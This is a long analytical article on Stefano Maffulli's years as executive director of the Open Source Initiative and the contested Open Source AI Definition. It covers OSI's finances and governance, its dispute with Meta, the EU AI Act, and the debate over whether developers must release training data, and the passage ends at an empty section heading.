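# Stefano Maffulli at the Open Source Initiative, 2021–2025: the decision to define open source AI and the dispute over it

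## OSI before 2021 and Maffulli's appointment

Stefano Maffulli was executive director of the Open Source Initiative (OSI) from September 2021 to October 2025. OSI is the US nonprofit that maintains the Open Source Definition (OSD), the standard test of whether a software licence counts as open source. Under Maffulli, OSI wrote a second definition, for artificial intelligence, which divided people who had relied on the first. Critics disagreed with OSI about whether it should have defined open source AI at all, whether developers may withhold training data, and whether members who disagreed got a fair say.

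### The definition and its authority

Bruce Perens and Eric Raymond founded OSI in 1998. Perens wrote the Open Source Definition (OSD), which began in 1997 as a policy of Debian, a volunteer-built version of the Linux operating system. OSI adopted the text after removing the references to Debian, according to an early OSI history page. Perens left a year after the founding over philosophical differences, according to eWeek's *Open Source Initiative Changes Leaders* (2005).

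A software licence sets out what other people may do with the code. The OSD lists ten criteria a licence must meet to count as open source. Among other things, the program must come with its source code, anyone may redistribute or change it, and the licence may not exclude any group of people or field of use. The list saves work because a programmer or company lawyer who sees an OSI-approved licence already knows roughly what it allows.

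The ten criteria draw on the older free software movement's four freedoms to use, study, modify and share a program. With ordinary software, the source code and a suitable licence secure all four. They are harder to secure for AI models, because a model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads source code. A model has open weights if anyone can download them, whether or not the developer also publishes the training code and data. On 28 October 2024, OSI released version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), its statement of what an AI system must provide to be called open source. The definition applies the four freedoms to the whole system and requires more than the weights.

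No law stops a company from calling any licence "open source". Yet people in the field generally accept that a licence is not open source until OSI has approved it, as FOSS Force, a news site that covers free and open source software, noted in 2026. OSI has some legal protection through two marks, "Certified Open Source" and "Open Source Approved License", which its 2024 review, *A year of tremendous progress*, lists as marks it enforces. These cover only the claim that OSI has approved something, not the phrase "open source" itself. OSI's authority otherwise depends on developers, companies and governments accepting its decisions, so a contested definition is riskier for OSI than it would be for a regulator.

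### From volunteers to staff

OSI was tiny for most of its history. Tax filings collected on ProPublica's *Open Source Initiative* page put its revenue at $30,424 in 2011 and $209,500 in 2017. Volunteer directors did much of the work. Perens told eWeek in 2005 that the organisation had been "completely blocked for years" by bad relations on the board.

In October 2013 the Open Source Initiative's board voted six to none to make Patrick Masson an offer (*OSI Board Meeting Minutes, Wednesday, October 2, 2013*). Masson served as general manager for seven years. The job covered day-to-day office management, while the president of the board, an unpaid volunteer, kept the executive responsibilities.

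The board decided to change this in 2020. At a meeting on 14 August the directors discussed becoming an advisory board and hiring a "head of OSI", a post they had only loosely defined. They also voted eight to none to suspend three of their own committees. The minutes (Open Source Initiative, 2020) also record that Deb Nicholson had agreed to become interim general manager from 1 September. Nicholson came from the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects. In *Announcing OSI's New Interim General Manager*, the board thanked Masson as its "first full-time employee" and said that Masson would stay on as a consultant during the changeover.

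Nicholson ran OSI for a year with a few part-time staff while the board looked for a permanent head. According to OSI's *The Evolution of OSI as a Workplace*, published during the search, the organisation had one full-time employee and hoped to reach two or three. It offered the new director at least $150,000 a year but was still too small to set up a health plan. OSI said it was making the change because an organisation cannot respond quickly if staff must refer minor tasks back to a volunteer board whose members all have other responsibilities.

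### What the executive director decides

The board worked out the division of labour in a slide deck dated 4 September 2020, *Building a bridge to a stronger OSI*. The board would set the mission and strategic direction, approve the budget, and hire or fire the head of OSI. The head would help shape the strategy, turn it into plans and a draft budget, and hire and manage everyone else. The wider community could "inform" the mission but not decide it.

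The same slides distinguish a general manager, who carries out the board's plan, from an executive director, who "has the authority to run the organization" and decides whether, and how, to act on the board's suggestions. The wording gives the director broad authority but reads like a stock job description, and OSI later defined the role more narrowly. In Open Source Initiative's *Organization & Operations* (2009), a page that OSI has since updated, the executive director manages daily affairs "at the direction of the Board", takes on whatever the board delegates, and manages staff, volunteers and interns.

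In practice Maffulli had a good deal of discretion. *A personal letter from Catharina Maracke, Chair of the Open Source Initiative* (2023) describes Maffulli as "taking full responsibility for operational implementation". According to OSI's *Board Organization & Operations*, Maffulli also sat with directors on the fundraising, finance, licence and standards committees. Roughly, then, the executive director could decide how to run a project and whom to hire for it, while the board kept control of strategy, the budget and, by implication, the adoption of a new definition in OSI's name.

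The board also decides who sits on it. Under Open Source Initiative's *Bylaws* (2006), the corporation "shall have no members" in the legal sense, and the directors elect their own successors. The individuals OSI calls members vote on four of the twelve seats, and affiliates, which are member organisations, vote on another four. The board fills the remaining four itself. But Open Source Initiative's *Board of directors* describes both votes as advisory, with the board making the formal appointments.

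Every director must also sign a board agreement, which the board began to draft with the 2020 slides. Those slides already included the agreement's most consequential idea, that directors who disagree with a decision still commit to it. The agreement came to include a promise to support board decisions in public.

### The appointment

OSI announced Maffulli as its "first Executive Director" on 8 September 2021. In the announcement, Joshua Simmons, who then led the board, said OSI could now "deprecate the role of President" and have a board chair instead (Open Source Initiative, 2021). Nicholson and Maffulli had set aside a month for the handover.

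Maffulli came from free software advocacy and, more recently, from marketing. Maffulli co-founded and led the Italian chapter of Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for the four freedoms, from 2001 to 2007. Sched's *Stefano Maffuli*, a 2019 conference biography, also lists time at MadeInLinux, an Italian Linux distributor; community management at the software company Funambol; and work on Twitter's expansion in Italy, which involved recruiting television stars and astronauts to tweet. Maffulli then worked on OpenStack, a large open source project for running cloud computing, at the hosting company Rackspace from 2011 and at the project's own foundation until June 2015, according to a member profile at OpenStack. Marketing jobs at DreamHost, Scality and Stackwatch followed, according to The Org's *Stefano Maffulli*. Nothing in these biographies suggests a background in machine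 learning.

Maffulli's stated aims on appointment were mostly to defend the existing Open Source Definition (OSD) against the "zombies of shared source, limited-use and proprietary software", which Maffulli said the movement had buried in the 1990s. Shared source was Microsoft's name for letting outsiders see code without giving them full open source rights. Limited-use licences restrict who may use a program or for what purpose, which the OSD forbids. Maffulli mentioned AI once, between cloud computing and blockchain in a list of technologies that offered new opportunities.

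Describing Maffulli as OSI's first executive director needs a qualification. eWeek's 2005 report called Lawrence Rosen, a lawyer, OSI's "one-time executive director", a phrase taken from a press release that the Open Source Initiative (2007) later put on its website. Rosen (2006), in *CV of Lawrence Rosen*, dates the role to 1999–2001, during his longer tenure as general counsel and corporate secretary from 1998 to 2005. A 2002 meeting notice, NBLUG's *The Legalities of Open Source and Linux* (2002), still listed him as executive director, so the end date is a little uncertain.

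Rosen's job at OSI was clearly not full-time. Throughout those years he was running a law firm and serving as an assistant city attorney in Redwood City, California, and his CV lists the legal work for OSI as pro bono. OSI's official address was his law office, and the bylaws still give that address as the principal office. Maffulli was therefore OSI's first full-time executive director, though Masson was its first full-time employee.

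### Money, staff and members

OSI grew under Maffulli until 2024 and then shrank sharply. The table combines the tax filings with OSI's annual reports, including the *2023 Annual Report* (2024) and the *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

| Year | Revenue, tax filings | Revenue, annual reports | Sponsorships | Cash at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $556,000 | – | – | $280,000 |
| 2021 | $326,000 | – | – | $534,000 |
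| 2022 | $740,000 | $564,000 | – | $771,000 |
| 2023 | $812,000 | $776,000 | $353,000 | $896,000 |
| 2024 | $1,093,000 | $1,091,000 | $520,000 | $970,000 |
| 2025 | – | $667,000 | $357,000 | $432,000 |

OSI's revenue grew by a factor of about 2.4 between 2021 and 2024, after adjusting 2021 for money it was owed. Its tax filings show revenue more than tripling because they count money when it arrives, and the amount that others owed OSI rose by $132,000 during 2021. Adding this back puts 2021 revenue at about $460,000. That year was also a low point, and revenue in 2024 was roughly double that of 2018, before the pandemic. Grants provided $249,000 of the 2024 peak, up from zero the year before.

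In 2025, Maffulli's last year, OSI's revenue fell by 39 percent, it ran a deficit of $462,000, and its cash fell by more than half. The annual report calls the deficit a "deliberate, board authorized mobilization of capital" to pay for policy work, governance reform and the search for a new director. It attributes the fall in revenue to weaker technology sponsorship, the change of director and a limited pursuit of grants. The accounts make "deliberate" hard to accept. Spending rose by only $94,000 while revenue fell by $424,000, so most of the deficit came from lost income. The vacancy can't explain much of that loss, since Maffulli did not leave until October. The board may well have chosen to keep spending as revenue fell, which is defensible but different from what the report describes.

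In *Keep changing*, his farewell post for the Open Source Initiative (OSI), Maffulli wrote that OSI had gone from "a staff of one to a professional team" and its membership "from hundreds to thousands".

Siviq's *Open Source Initiative*, which reproduces OSI's filing for 2021, lists four employees over that year, though only one post was full-time during the director search. The 2024 filing, also on Siviq, lists one employee, Maffulli, who was paid $188,678. OSI paid most of its team as contractors. Its spending on miscellaneous outside services rose from $88,000 in 2021 to $416,000 in 2024, including $114,600 to one policy consultancy. OSI's *OSI charts next phase for the organization with executive director search* (2025) credits Maffulli with hiring "a team of full-time professionals". "Full-time" may describe the hours people worked, but for 2024 it cannot mean that the team was on the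 payroll.

OSI reported about 2,800 members in 2023 and 5,000 in 2024. A member asked in the forum thread *OSI’s board of directors in 2025* whether the 5,000 included people on the free Basic tier, which carries no vote. Both totals almost certainly do, judging by OSI's income from membership dues, which was $26,000 in 2024. The cheapest paid tier cost $50 a year, according to *How to Vote in the 2025 OSI Election*, a guide by a candidate for the board (Whitacre, 2025). If the price was the same in 2024, OSI had at most about 520 paying members, or roughly one in ten of the total. Dues had risen by just $3,000 since 2023, while reported membership had grown by some 80 percent.

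The forum member also noticed that the number of people voting had hardly changed. Individual members cast 164, 194 and 158 votes in the three years for which the post gives figures.

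## Why Maffulli made AI the main project, and whether OSI should have

Maffulli traces OSI's turn to AI to GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests lines of code or whole functions as a programmer types. GitHub launched Copilot's technical preview on 29 June 2021 (GitHub, 2021), but Maffulli's farewell post for OSI dates the announcement to October 2021, a month after he started the job. A 2023 interview with him on the trade site Datanami gives the same wrong date. He may have been thinking of the updates GitHub showed at its October conference, which were covered in Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Updates Copilot 'AI Pair Programmer' and Codespaces (Online VS Code)* (2021).

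Copilot was already ten weeks old when OSI announced Maffulli's appointment, but his statement that day mentioned AI only in passing. He seems to have formed his view of AI after taking the job.

OpenAI had trained the model behind Copilot partly on public source code, which raised a copyright question. As Maffulli read more about neural networks, he told Datanami, "it dawned on me again that there were new artifacts, new things". Nobody had written the model's weights, and the OSD did not mention anything like them.

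### From a podcast to a definition

OSI began its work on AI with a podcast, *Deep Dive: AI*, which Maffulli introduced in July 2022. Its guests covered subjects from copyright to why Debian would not distribute AI models any time soon, according to OSI's timeline. Four online panels followed that October, and a 20-page report in February 2023. In its final report on the project, OSI said the main lesson was that the traditional view of software licensing could not cover AI systems.

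At the start of 2023 OSI proposed a drafting process to its partner organisations, modelled on that of GPLv3, a major free software licence, and running through 2024 into 2025. The partners all worried that this was too slow. They feared that "open source AI" would lose any clear meaning in the meantime, or that EU regulators would define it without them. The board therefore set a deadline of October 2024. It also required that the definition have support from people who build, deploy, use and are affected by AI, and that some existing systems pass it.

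OSI spent most of 2023 consulting. It held meetings in San Francisco, Portland, Geneva and Bilbao, and a webinar series in September. That month Datanami reported that OSI hoped to have a release candidate by October 2023, but it took a year longer. In the autumn OSI hired Do Big Good, a firm that specialises in "co-design", in which the people affected by a decision help to make it. Participants at workshops in Raleigh, Monterey and Addis Ababa then adapted the four freedoms to AI. After complaints that in-person meetings shut people out, the work moved online in early 2024.

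Four groups of volunteers each examined one system: the language models Llama 2, BLOOM and Pythia, and OpenCV, a computer vision library. Working from a checklist in the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, they voted on which components a person would need in order to use, study, modify and share the system. OSI added up the votes and divided the components into required and optional, "arbitrarily" by its own account, to have something to test. It classed training datasets as optional. Only the Llama 2 group had been able to vote against components as well as for them. OSI learned of this only in September 2024, when someone raised it on the forum, and said that removing the votes against components did not change the result.

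Volunteers next checked 13 systems against the drafts. Most could not finish, because they could not find the documentation they needed. OSI published these results:

| Outcome | Systems |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia (EleutherAI), OLMo (Ai2), Amber and CrystalCoder (LLM360), T5 (Google) |
| Would pass under a different licence | BLOOM (BigScience), StarCoder2 (BigCode), Falcon (TII) |
| Failed for lack of required components | Llama 2 (Meta), Grok (xAI), Phi-2 (Microsoft), Mixtral (Mistral) |

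The final text needed endorsements from at least five representatives of each of six stakeholder groups, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*. OSI released it on 28 October 2024 at All Things Open, a conference in Raleigh. In the announcement, Carlo Piana, who then chaired the board, called the process "well-developed, thorough, inclusive and fair" (Open Source Initiative, 2024). In its final report, however, OSI lists complaints that the process was undemocratic and the choice of volunteers biased, and concedes that the pace "occasionally hindered consensus building". Some companies did not have time to agree on an official position before the text was final.

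OSI has never given a consistent figure for how many people took part. The final report says more than 50 volunteers, from "30+ countries" in its summary and "nearly 30" further down. Maffulli's farewell post says "over 50 global experts". Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) gives over 100 participants from 27 countries, while Gizmodo reported more than 35 countries at the release. The figures for the 2023 webinars also differ, with 17 sessions and 34 speakers in Open Source Initiative's *Deep Dive* (2023) and 18 sessions and 37 speakers in the final report. The larger totals may include people who attended a workshop without joining a working group. By any of these counts, the group was small for one speaking for a worldwide field, though far more people took part than in writing the OSD, which had a single author.

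The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a US research funder, paid for the international outreach. OSI received $249,000 in grants in 2024, so Sloan gave at most about that much that year.

### Maffulli's case

Maffulli's main fear was that AI would make open source irrelevant. In his 2023 talk to open source lawyers, *The importance of Open Source AI and the challenges of liberating data*, he said that the iPhone and Amazon's cloud service AWS had "passed us by". Open source developers had told people not to buy locked phones and dismissed the cloud as "someone else's computer", while the industry moved to both. If the same happened with AI, he said, "we could kiss over 35 years of history goodbye".

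Maffulli's *Open Source's lost decade* gives an example. From 2016 the Italian government set out to build its digital infrastructure on open source software, much as OSI and others had urged for years. When Maffulli looked at the code, he found that it depended on proprietary cloud functions. Twenty years earlier he could have told officials to switch to Linux, but now he had no practical alternative to offer.

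The history is a good reason to take AI seriously but a weaker reason to write a definition. No wording of the OSD could have stopped Apple from locking the iPhone, and Italy's problem was that nobody had built an open replacement for the cloud services it used. Maffulli himself calls in the essay for new open platforms as well as new ways to judge them, and a definition helps only with the judging.

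His argument about source code bears more directly on the definition. The OSD requires a program's source in the form a programmer would prefer to use when changing it. That form is clear for ordinary software, but for a trained model it depends on the change. Someone adapting a model to a new task can start from the weights and add their own data, without seeing the original training set. Someone trying to find out why the model gives a certain answer, or to rebuild it differently, needs the training code and at least a good account of the data. TFiR's *Principles Of Open Source And Freedom Can Still Be Applied To AI*, a summary of a 2023 interview, reports that OSI's discussion groups were asking whether the dataset is the equivalent of source code or whether the model itself could be.

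The law is different too. The OSD relies on copyright working in roughly the same way across the world, but privacy, contract and labour law also govern data, and they vary by country. Maffulli wanted OSI to establish principles and take them to policymakers. He did not conclude that it should write AI licences.

Maffulli argued that a definition was urgent because people were already using the term "open source AI" and legislators were writing it into law. If OSI left it undefined, he argued, companies would stretch it to fit their products or governments would invent their own meaning, and either could weaken the OSD. Others shared his concern. In August 2024 Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, asked the sponsor of a California AI safety bill to work with OSI on a precise definition, as The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta’s beef with the open-source AI community*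 reported.

Maffulli also insisted that a system either is open source or is not, and at a 2025 conference he called the definition a "binary gate threshold". Linux and BSD, another family of operating systems, have quite different licences, but both qualify as open source. The OSD has always worked this way, and a yes-or-no answer is far easier to act on than a score.

### Meta and openwashing

Maffulli criticised Meta more than any other company. He accused it of openwashing, which means calling a product open source when its terms or missing parts deny users the freedoms the term implies. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and called it open source, but its licence required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to get Meta's permission, which Fortune (2023) interpreted as aimed at other technology giants. According to Maffulli's essay, Meta had earlier released parts of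 the first LLaMA under the GPLv3, then sent legal demands to people distributing a modified version, even though the licence allowed this.

Maffulli told The Economist in August 2024 that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "is really bullying the industry to follow his lead". He suggested that Meta might be using the "open source" label to get lighter treatment under AI laws. In October he told the Financial Times that Meta's use of the term was "extremely damaging". According to Mobile World Live, he said that Google and Microsoft had stopped promoting their models as open source, but that talks with Meta had failed.

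Meta replied that existing definitions of open source software "do not encompass the complexities of today's rapidly advancing AI models". Maffulli shared that premise, but Meta drew the opposite conclusion and argued for a spectrum of openness, saying that few models met OSI's draft and none of those was state of the art. The list of systems that passed supports Meta on the facts, but that doesn't make Llama open source. A standard can be hard to meet and still be right, and Meta's licence had problems unrelated to the cost of building large models.

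### Objections and replies

Bruce Perens, who wrote the OSD, would apply it to AI unchanged. OSI's handling of Llama lends this some support. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, published after the OSAID, OSI wrote that there was "no need to bring up" the new definition to judge Llama 3, because the licence already broke the OSD's rules against discriminating between users and restricting fields of use. So OSI did not need a new definition to reject Llama, the worst case of openwashing and the one Maffulli cited most.

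Mistral's Mixtral is a harder case. Its weights carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which OSI approved long ago, but OSI failed the model because Mistral had not released other components. Whether Mixtral would also fail under the OSD depends on whether its weights count as source code. Perens's approach therefore still needs somebody to decide what source code means for a model, and that ruling would have to settle many of the same questions as a new definition. The ruling would at least be shorter, and OSI would not have had two definitions to defend.

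Peter Zaitsev, co-founder of the database company Percona, prefers a spectrum. Amanda Brock, who heads the British industry body OpenUK, doubts that the term fits AI, and OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) judges it "likely better" to measure openness component by component. A grade carries more information, since it can show that OLMo, whose makers publish the training data, is far more open than Mixtral, and that Mixtral has fewer restrictions than Llama. Maffulli answers that a spectrum lets every company claim to be somewhere on it.

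The two approaches are less opposed than they sound. OSI started from a checklist of components and set a cutoff for what counts as open source. Anyone who has to decide whether a legal exemption applies will also need a cutoff. The weakness in OSI's position is where and how it set this one, not that it set one at all.

Stephen O'Grady, an analyst at RedMonk, is more sceptical and doubts that "open source" can be applied to AI models in any form. In a conference report for RedMonk (2026), he wrote that data "inevitably was the sticking point". OSI's best reply is that companies and legislators were already using the term, and declining to define it would not have stopped them. But OSI could instead have insisted that people use a different word for models released without their data and code, and much of the industry has since adopted one.

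OSI's directors faced questions about the project the day after the release, at a public session attended by about 30 people. Joe Brockmeier, a journalist at the Linux news site LWN, told them that many people felt OSI had chased a "shiny ball nobody asked it to chase", and asked what they planned to do about the loss of trust. *OSI board AMA at All Things Open* (Brockmeier, 2024) records their answers.

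Tracy Hinds said people had "asked and even demanded" a definition. Sayeed Choudhury pointed to coming regulation that used the term without defining it, and asked who was better placed than OSI to define it. Gaël Blondelle said the aim was to protect the original definition from vendors who misused the words, because "otherwise we would have lost some ground". Thierry Carrez said OSI's traditional supporters had been heard, but alongside many others, which had frustrated them.

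Hinds then returned to the question and said the board had "felt that letdown". She acknowledged that developers and lawyers felt let down, and said the board had to mend the relationship and would work to show them what OSI did for them.

Hinds was right that people had asked, but those on record are mostly foundations, AI research groups and partners whom OSI had itself approached. Brockmeier was describing the developers who had given OSI its standing, and nothing the directors said shows that those developers had wanted this. Pamela Chestek, a lawyer on the board, also unintentionally supported Perens's point. When a system has a commercial restriction, she said, "that's just not open source", and there is no need to consider what its makers disclosed about the data.

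### The test in law

Maffulli's policy argument is the easiest to check, because the EU's AI Act gives open source special treatment in two places. One exemption covers AI systems, meaning finished products. It doesn't apply to the systems that carry most of the Act's obligations, such as those that deal directly with people, so it has "little practical effect", according to the law firm Orrick's guide *The EU AI Act* (2024).

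The exemption for general-purpose models, such as large language models, matters more. Developers who qualify need not keep technical documentation for regulators, supply documentation to companies building on the model, or appoint an EU representative if they are based outside the EU. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Models that pose a "systemic risk" get no exemption, and the Act presumes such a risk if training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets out these rules, which took effect in August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026.

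To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge. Unlike the OSAID, the Act does not require the training code or a detailed account of the data, so the exemption covers what OSI calls open weights. The French consultancy inno3 calls the Act's definition of open source "minimalist".

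So Maffulli was right that legislators would come up with their own meaning, but OSI was too late to stop them. The Act became law in August 2024, almost three months before OSI finished the OSAID. OSI later regretted its haste, which had not been enough to get its definition into the Act.

OSI had another chance in 2025, when the Commission consulted on guidelines for interpreting the Act. The Commission set out what a free and open source licence must allow without referring to the OSAID. Like OSI, it rejected licences that cap the number of users, such as Llama's. But it accepted proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses, while the OSD does not allow any restriction on fields of use. So for now, the EU's main regulator of AI models and OSI disagree on a basic point about what open source means, though the guidelines are not binding and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

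OSI rushed the OSAID largely for the sake of policy, but after two years the definition has little official support. No legislature, regulator or procurement office appears to have adopted or cited it in a law, official guideline or purchasing rule in 2025 or 2026. The French government's digital directorate did endorse it. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, which keeps a standard for open technology that serves development goals, said at the release that it would build on the OSAID when updating that standard. The definition could still influence later laws, as lawyers suggested in JD Supra's *Opening up about AI*, and OpenUK reports that the G7 governments were examining in 2026 what AI openness means.

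### What companies call their models

Companies have changed their language more than governments have. OpenUK describes a shift from "open source" to "open weight", and OSI's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) reports that by September 2026 scores of businesses were publicly backing models they called "open-weight". This is roughly the distinction Maffulli wanted, but it is hard to say how much credit OSI deserves. He reported that Google and Microsoft had dropped the term "open source" before the OSAID was out, so pressure and publicity may have done more than the text. The change was also incomplete. In 2025 OSI was still complaining that many people used "open source AI" for weights alone. ITPro's *Meta faces new ‘open washing’ accusations with AI whitepaper* reported that Meta was accused again after sponsoring a Linux Foundation paper on the benefits of open source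 AI.

Mozilla, SUSE, Bloomberg and the Eclipse Foundation all endorsed the OSAID, so OpenUK overstates when it says the definition "did not gain support". But the OSAID has not become the common reference that the OSD did. Mozilla itself presented a new framework for open source AI in August 2026, in *A New Approach to Open Source AI*. The OSD seems to have more influence. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that five of the ten most used open models carry an OSI-approved licence, although OSI cautions that this does not mean they meet the OSAID.

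## The dispute over training data

Most objections to the wording of the OSAID concern its rule that a developer must describe a model's training data but does not have to release it. Maffulli defended this rule, and in 2025 he repeatedly described it as stricter than it is.

### What version 1.0 requires

Under version 1.0, a developer who wants to call a system open source must publish its parameters (the weights and other settings), its code, and what the Open Source Initiative calls data information. The code must be complete, from the programs that filtered the raw data to those that run the finished model, and it must carry an OSI-approved licence. The same requirements apply to anything called an "open source model" or "open source weights", so a company can't avoid them by calling only the weights open source.

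Data information must be detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". It must include a full description of all the training data, including any that the developer cannot share. The description must cover where the data came from, what it contains, and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list all publicly available training data and where to find it, and all training data that others can get from a third party, even for a fee.

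The definition's rule on training data does not require anyone to release the data. Even for a public domain dataset, it is enough to describe the data and say where to download it. Wolters Kluwer's legal analysis *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* interprets the rule the same way.

The skilled-person test is vague about what data that person would use. Draft 0.0.8 specified "the same or similar data", as quoted in the Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, but the final version omits those words. It also gives no measure of "substantially equivalent".

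### Maffulli's version of the rule

At an OSI conference in October 2025, Maffulli's *Data is the key to Open Source AI* listed the third requirement as "Full dataset (unless legally impossible)". He had said much the same earlier that year at FOSDEM, a free software conference. In *An introduction to the Open Source AI Definition*, Maffulli (2025) said, "This is what is written in the definition". Slides for an OSPO Alliance (2025) session include "the actual dataset, when allowed".

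The definition contains no such words. OSI's guidance falls somewhere between the two. OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four classes and says developers must share the open class. The table compares the three versions and adds a fifth case, data that a developer could lawfully publish but prefers not to.

| Training data | Text of OSAID 1.0 | OSI's FAQ | Maffulli's 2025 summary |
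|---|---|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy, change and reshare it | Describe, and list where to get it | Share | Release |
| Public: anyone can inspect it online | Describe, and list where to get it | Disclose where to get it | Release if lawful |
| Obtainable: available on request or for a fee | Describe, and list where to get it | Disclose where to get it | Release if lawful |
| Unshareable: private patient records, for example | Describe | Describe in detail | Exempt |
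| Private, but lawful to publish | Describe | Share, as "legally shareable data" | Release |

The last row matters most because it shows where Maffulli's summary disagrees with the definition OSI adopted. A publisher might train a model on its own back catalogue, which it has the right to release but would rather sell. Maffulli's summary would require it to release the books or give up the "open source" label, but the definition lets it withhold them if its description of the training data would let a skilled person build an equivalent model from other books.

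When an audience member at FOSDEM questioned him, Maffulli said that people had to read the data and code requirements together, because the code must be complete enough to rebuild the dataset. That works when the raw material is public, but the code that cleaned a publisher's catalogue is no use to someone who doesn't have it. Maffulli then said "we ran out of time in October", which sounds like an admission that the wording was unfinished.

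His summary also has a loophole, because a company can make release "legally impossible" by signing a contract that forbids it. In its explanation of draft 0.0.8, OSI had considered a similar case, a model trained on data licensed from Reddit. It concluded that the model could qualify if another developer could build an equivalent from the Reddit pages in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web.

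### Why OSI lets developers withhold data

OSI's case is mostly legal. In its 2025 talks, the Open Source Initiative gave four reasons:

- Patients may consent to the use of their records for training but not to publication.
- Copyright differs between countries. Italy, for example, claims rights over images of Michelangelo's David.
- EU rules on text and data mining let developers train on copyrighted works but not redistribute them.
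- Any very large dataset will include some copyrighted works by accident, and OSI thinks that finding one should not cost a model its open source status.

The third reason, and the most awkward for anyone who wants to require open data, is that a European developer may be free to train on a collection of newspaper articles but still break the law by posting it. In the October 2024 All Things Open essay *For the good of us all*, Maffulli argued that requiring open source developers to publish their data would prevent them from using a legal permission that their proprietary competitors have.

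OSI's explanation of the draft also gives the example of EleutherAI's Pythia models, which are among the most open available. Their training set, the Pile, was public until it went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement. OSI thought it was probably still legal to share in Japan. It asked whether Pythia would be open source only in Japan if open source status depended on the dataset, and what would happen to programs already built on it. OSI could have dealt with later takedowns by judging a model on what its developer published at release, but legal differences between countries are harder to address.

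OSI also pointed out that developers who are open about their training data risk lawsuits. It suspected that proprietary developers had trained on the same questionable material, but this is much harder to prove when they don't disclose their data.

In his October 2025 talk, Maffulli said that programmers have spent more than 40 years putting copyright notices in files and tracking changes, while "copyright information doesn't travel with JPEGs". A photograph under a free licence can end up on a billboard that then appears in a film. A developer who wants to stay within the law may be unable to find out what can be published. For the same reason, many image datasets contain web addresses instead of pictures, so two people who download the pictures at different times may get different collections.

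Maffulli's essay also compares the data rule to an exception in the GPL. A developer who distributes a program under the GPL must supply its source code, but can leave out components that normally come with the operating system. The comparison fits public data quite well, since other people can get it for themselves. But it doesn't fit private data, because the GPL exception relies on users already having the missing part, and nobody outside a hospital has its patients' records.

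### A medical model

A hospital might train a model to find tumours in scans, starting with a public set of images and adding scans from its own patients, who agreed to let their scans be used for training but not published.

To meet the OSAID, the hospital publishes the weights and all its code. It lists the public images and says where to download them. It doesn't release its own scans, but it describes which patients it included, how it chose them, how doctors marked the tumours and how it prepared the files. The model would also pass under Maffulli's summary if the law makes the patients' refusal binding.

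A second hospital can adapt the model to its own scanners. It can also arrange its own patients' scans in the same format and train a new model from scratch, which is the use OSI describes in its FAQ. But it can't check whether the first hospital's doctors mislabelled tumours, because it has only that hospital's account of the labelling. A programmer who has no scans can't rebuild the model. The model therefore meets the definition only if the "skilled person" has scans to train on. OSI's FAQ implies that this person does, but the definition leaves it open.

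### The critics

Bradley Kühn, of the Software Freedom Conservancy, published his objections three days after the release, in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"* (2024). He argues that the public must be able to reproduce the process that built a system, and that OSI's data rule does not ensure this. He blames OSI's decision that a definition no existing system could meet would be pointless. He thinks OSI was bound to treat whatever the first companies had done as legitimate, because there were so few systems to look at in 2024.

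Kühn also argues that the mistake will be hard to undo, because once companies rely on version 1.0, OSI will find it nearly impossible to tell them in a later version that their systems are no longer open source. The OSD, by contrast, came after many years of practice with free software. He wanted OSI to reissue the document as "current recommendations" and to consult the novelists, painters and musicians whose work these systems learn from.

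Kühn admits that he doesn't know whether respecting users' rights requires public, freely licensed training data, and he expects an answer to take at least a decade. Maffulli quoted this admission in his 2025 slide deck, *Open Source and AI*, as evidence that the critics had not solved the problem either. They hadn't, but this supports Kühn's position more than OSI's, because if nobody knows the right rule, there is good reason to publish recommendations rather than a definition. Maffulli also called version 1.0 a "conversation starter" in the slides, which is close to what Kühn wanted OSI to call it.

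Luca Antiga, chief technology officer of Lightning AI, worried about businesses that adopt these models. He told BigDATAwire that if the data is at least a significant part of a model's source, then "we have an open source AI whose source is not open" (*OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data*, 2024). He thought the OSAID would give companies less assurance than the Apache 2.0 licence does, and predicted that they would demand the OSAID plus some conditions on data.

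An OSI forum thread about Antiga's objection, *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI*, gives the example of a developer who pays for stock photographs, trains a model on them and releases it under the OSAID. The photo agency's lawyers might then contact a company that built on the model.

Antiga is right about the risk but expects too much from open data. Apache 2.0 disclaims any warranty that the code doesn't infringe other people's rights, so it never fully protected businesses either. Publishing a dataset would not make its contents lawful to use, but it would let a company's lawyers look for problems before the company adopts the model. The description of the training data that OSI requires lets them do some of this, but less reliably.

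Paul Barker, who writes about Linux and open source, criticizes the final draft in *The Open Source AI Definition is not fit for purpose*. Barker argues that "data information" is not data, and that two of the four freedoms, to study and to modify, require the exact training data. Someone who retrains a model on similar data, Barker writes, will get different weights. They then can't tell how leaving out part of the original data would have changed the model, because the substitute data has changed it too.

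Barker led a discussion of the draft at OggCamp, a British open source event, where most speakers agreed. One compared training data to a programmer's private notes, which nobody expects to see with open source software. But retraining a model requires data, whereas a programmer can rebuild a program without its author's notes.

OSI replies in its FAQ that even a model's creators struggle to repeat a training run exactly. This weakens Barker's demand for an identical result, but it doesn't rule out the experiment he describes, which requires the training data. A researcher would train one model with the disputed part of the data and one without it, several times if necessary, and compare them.

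### What people can do without the data

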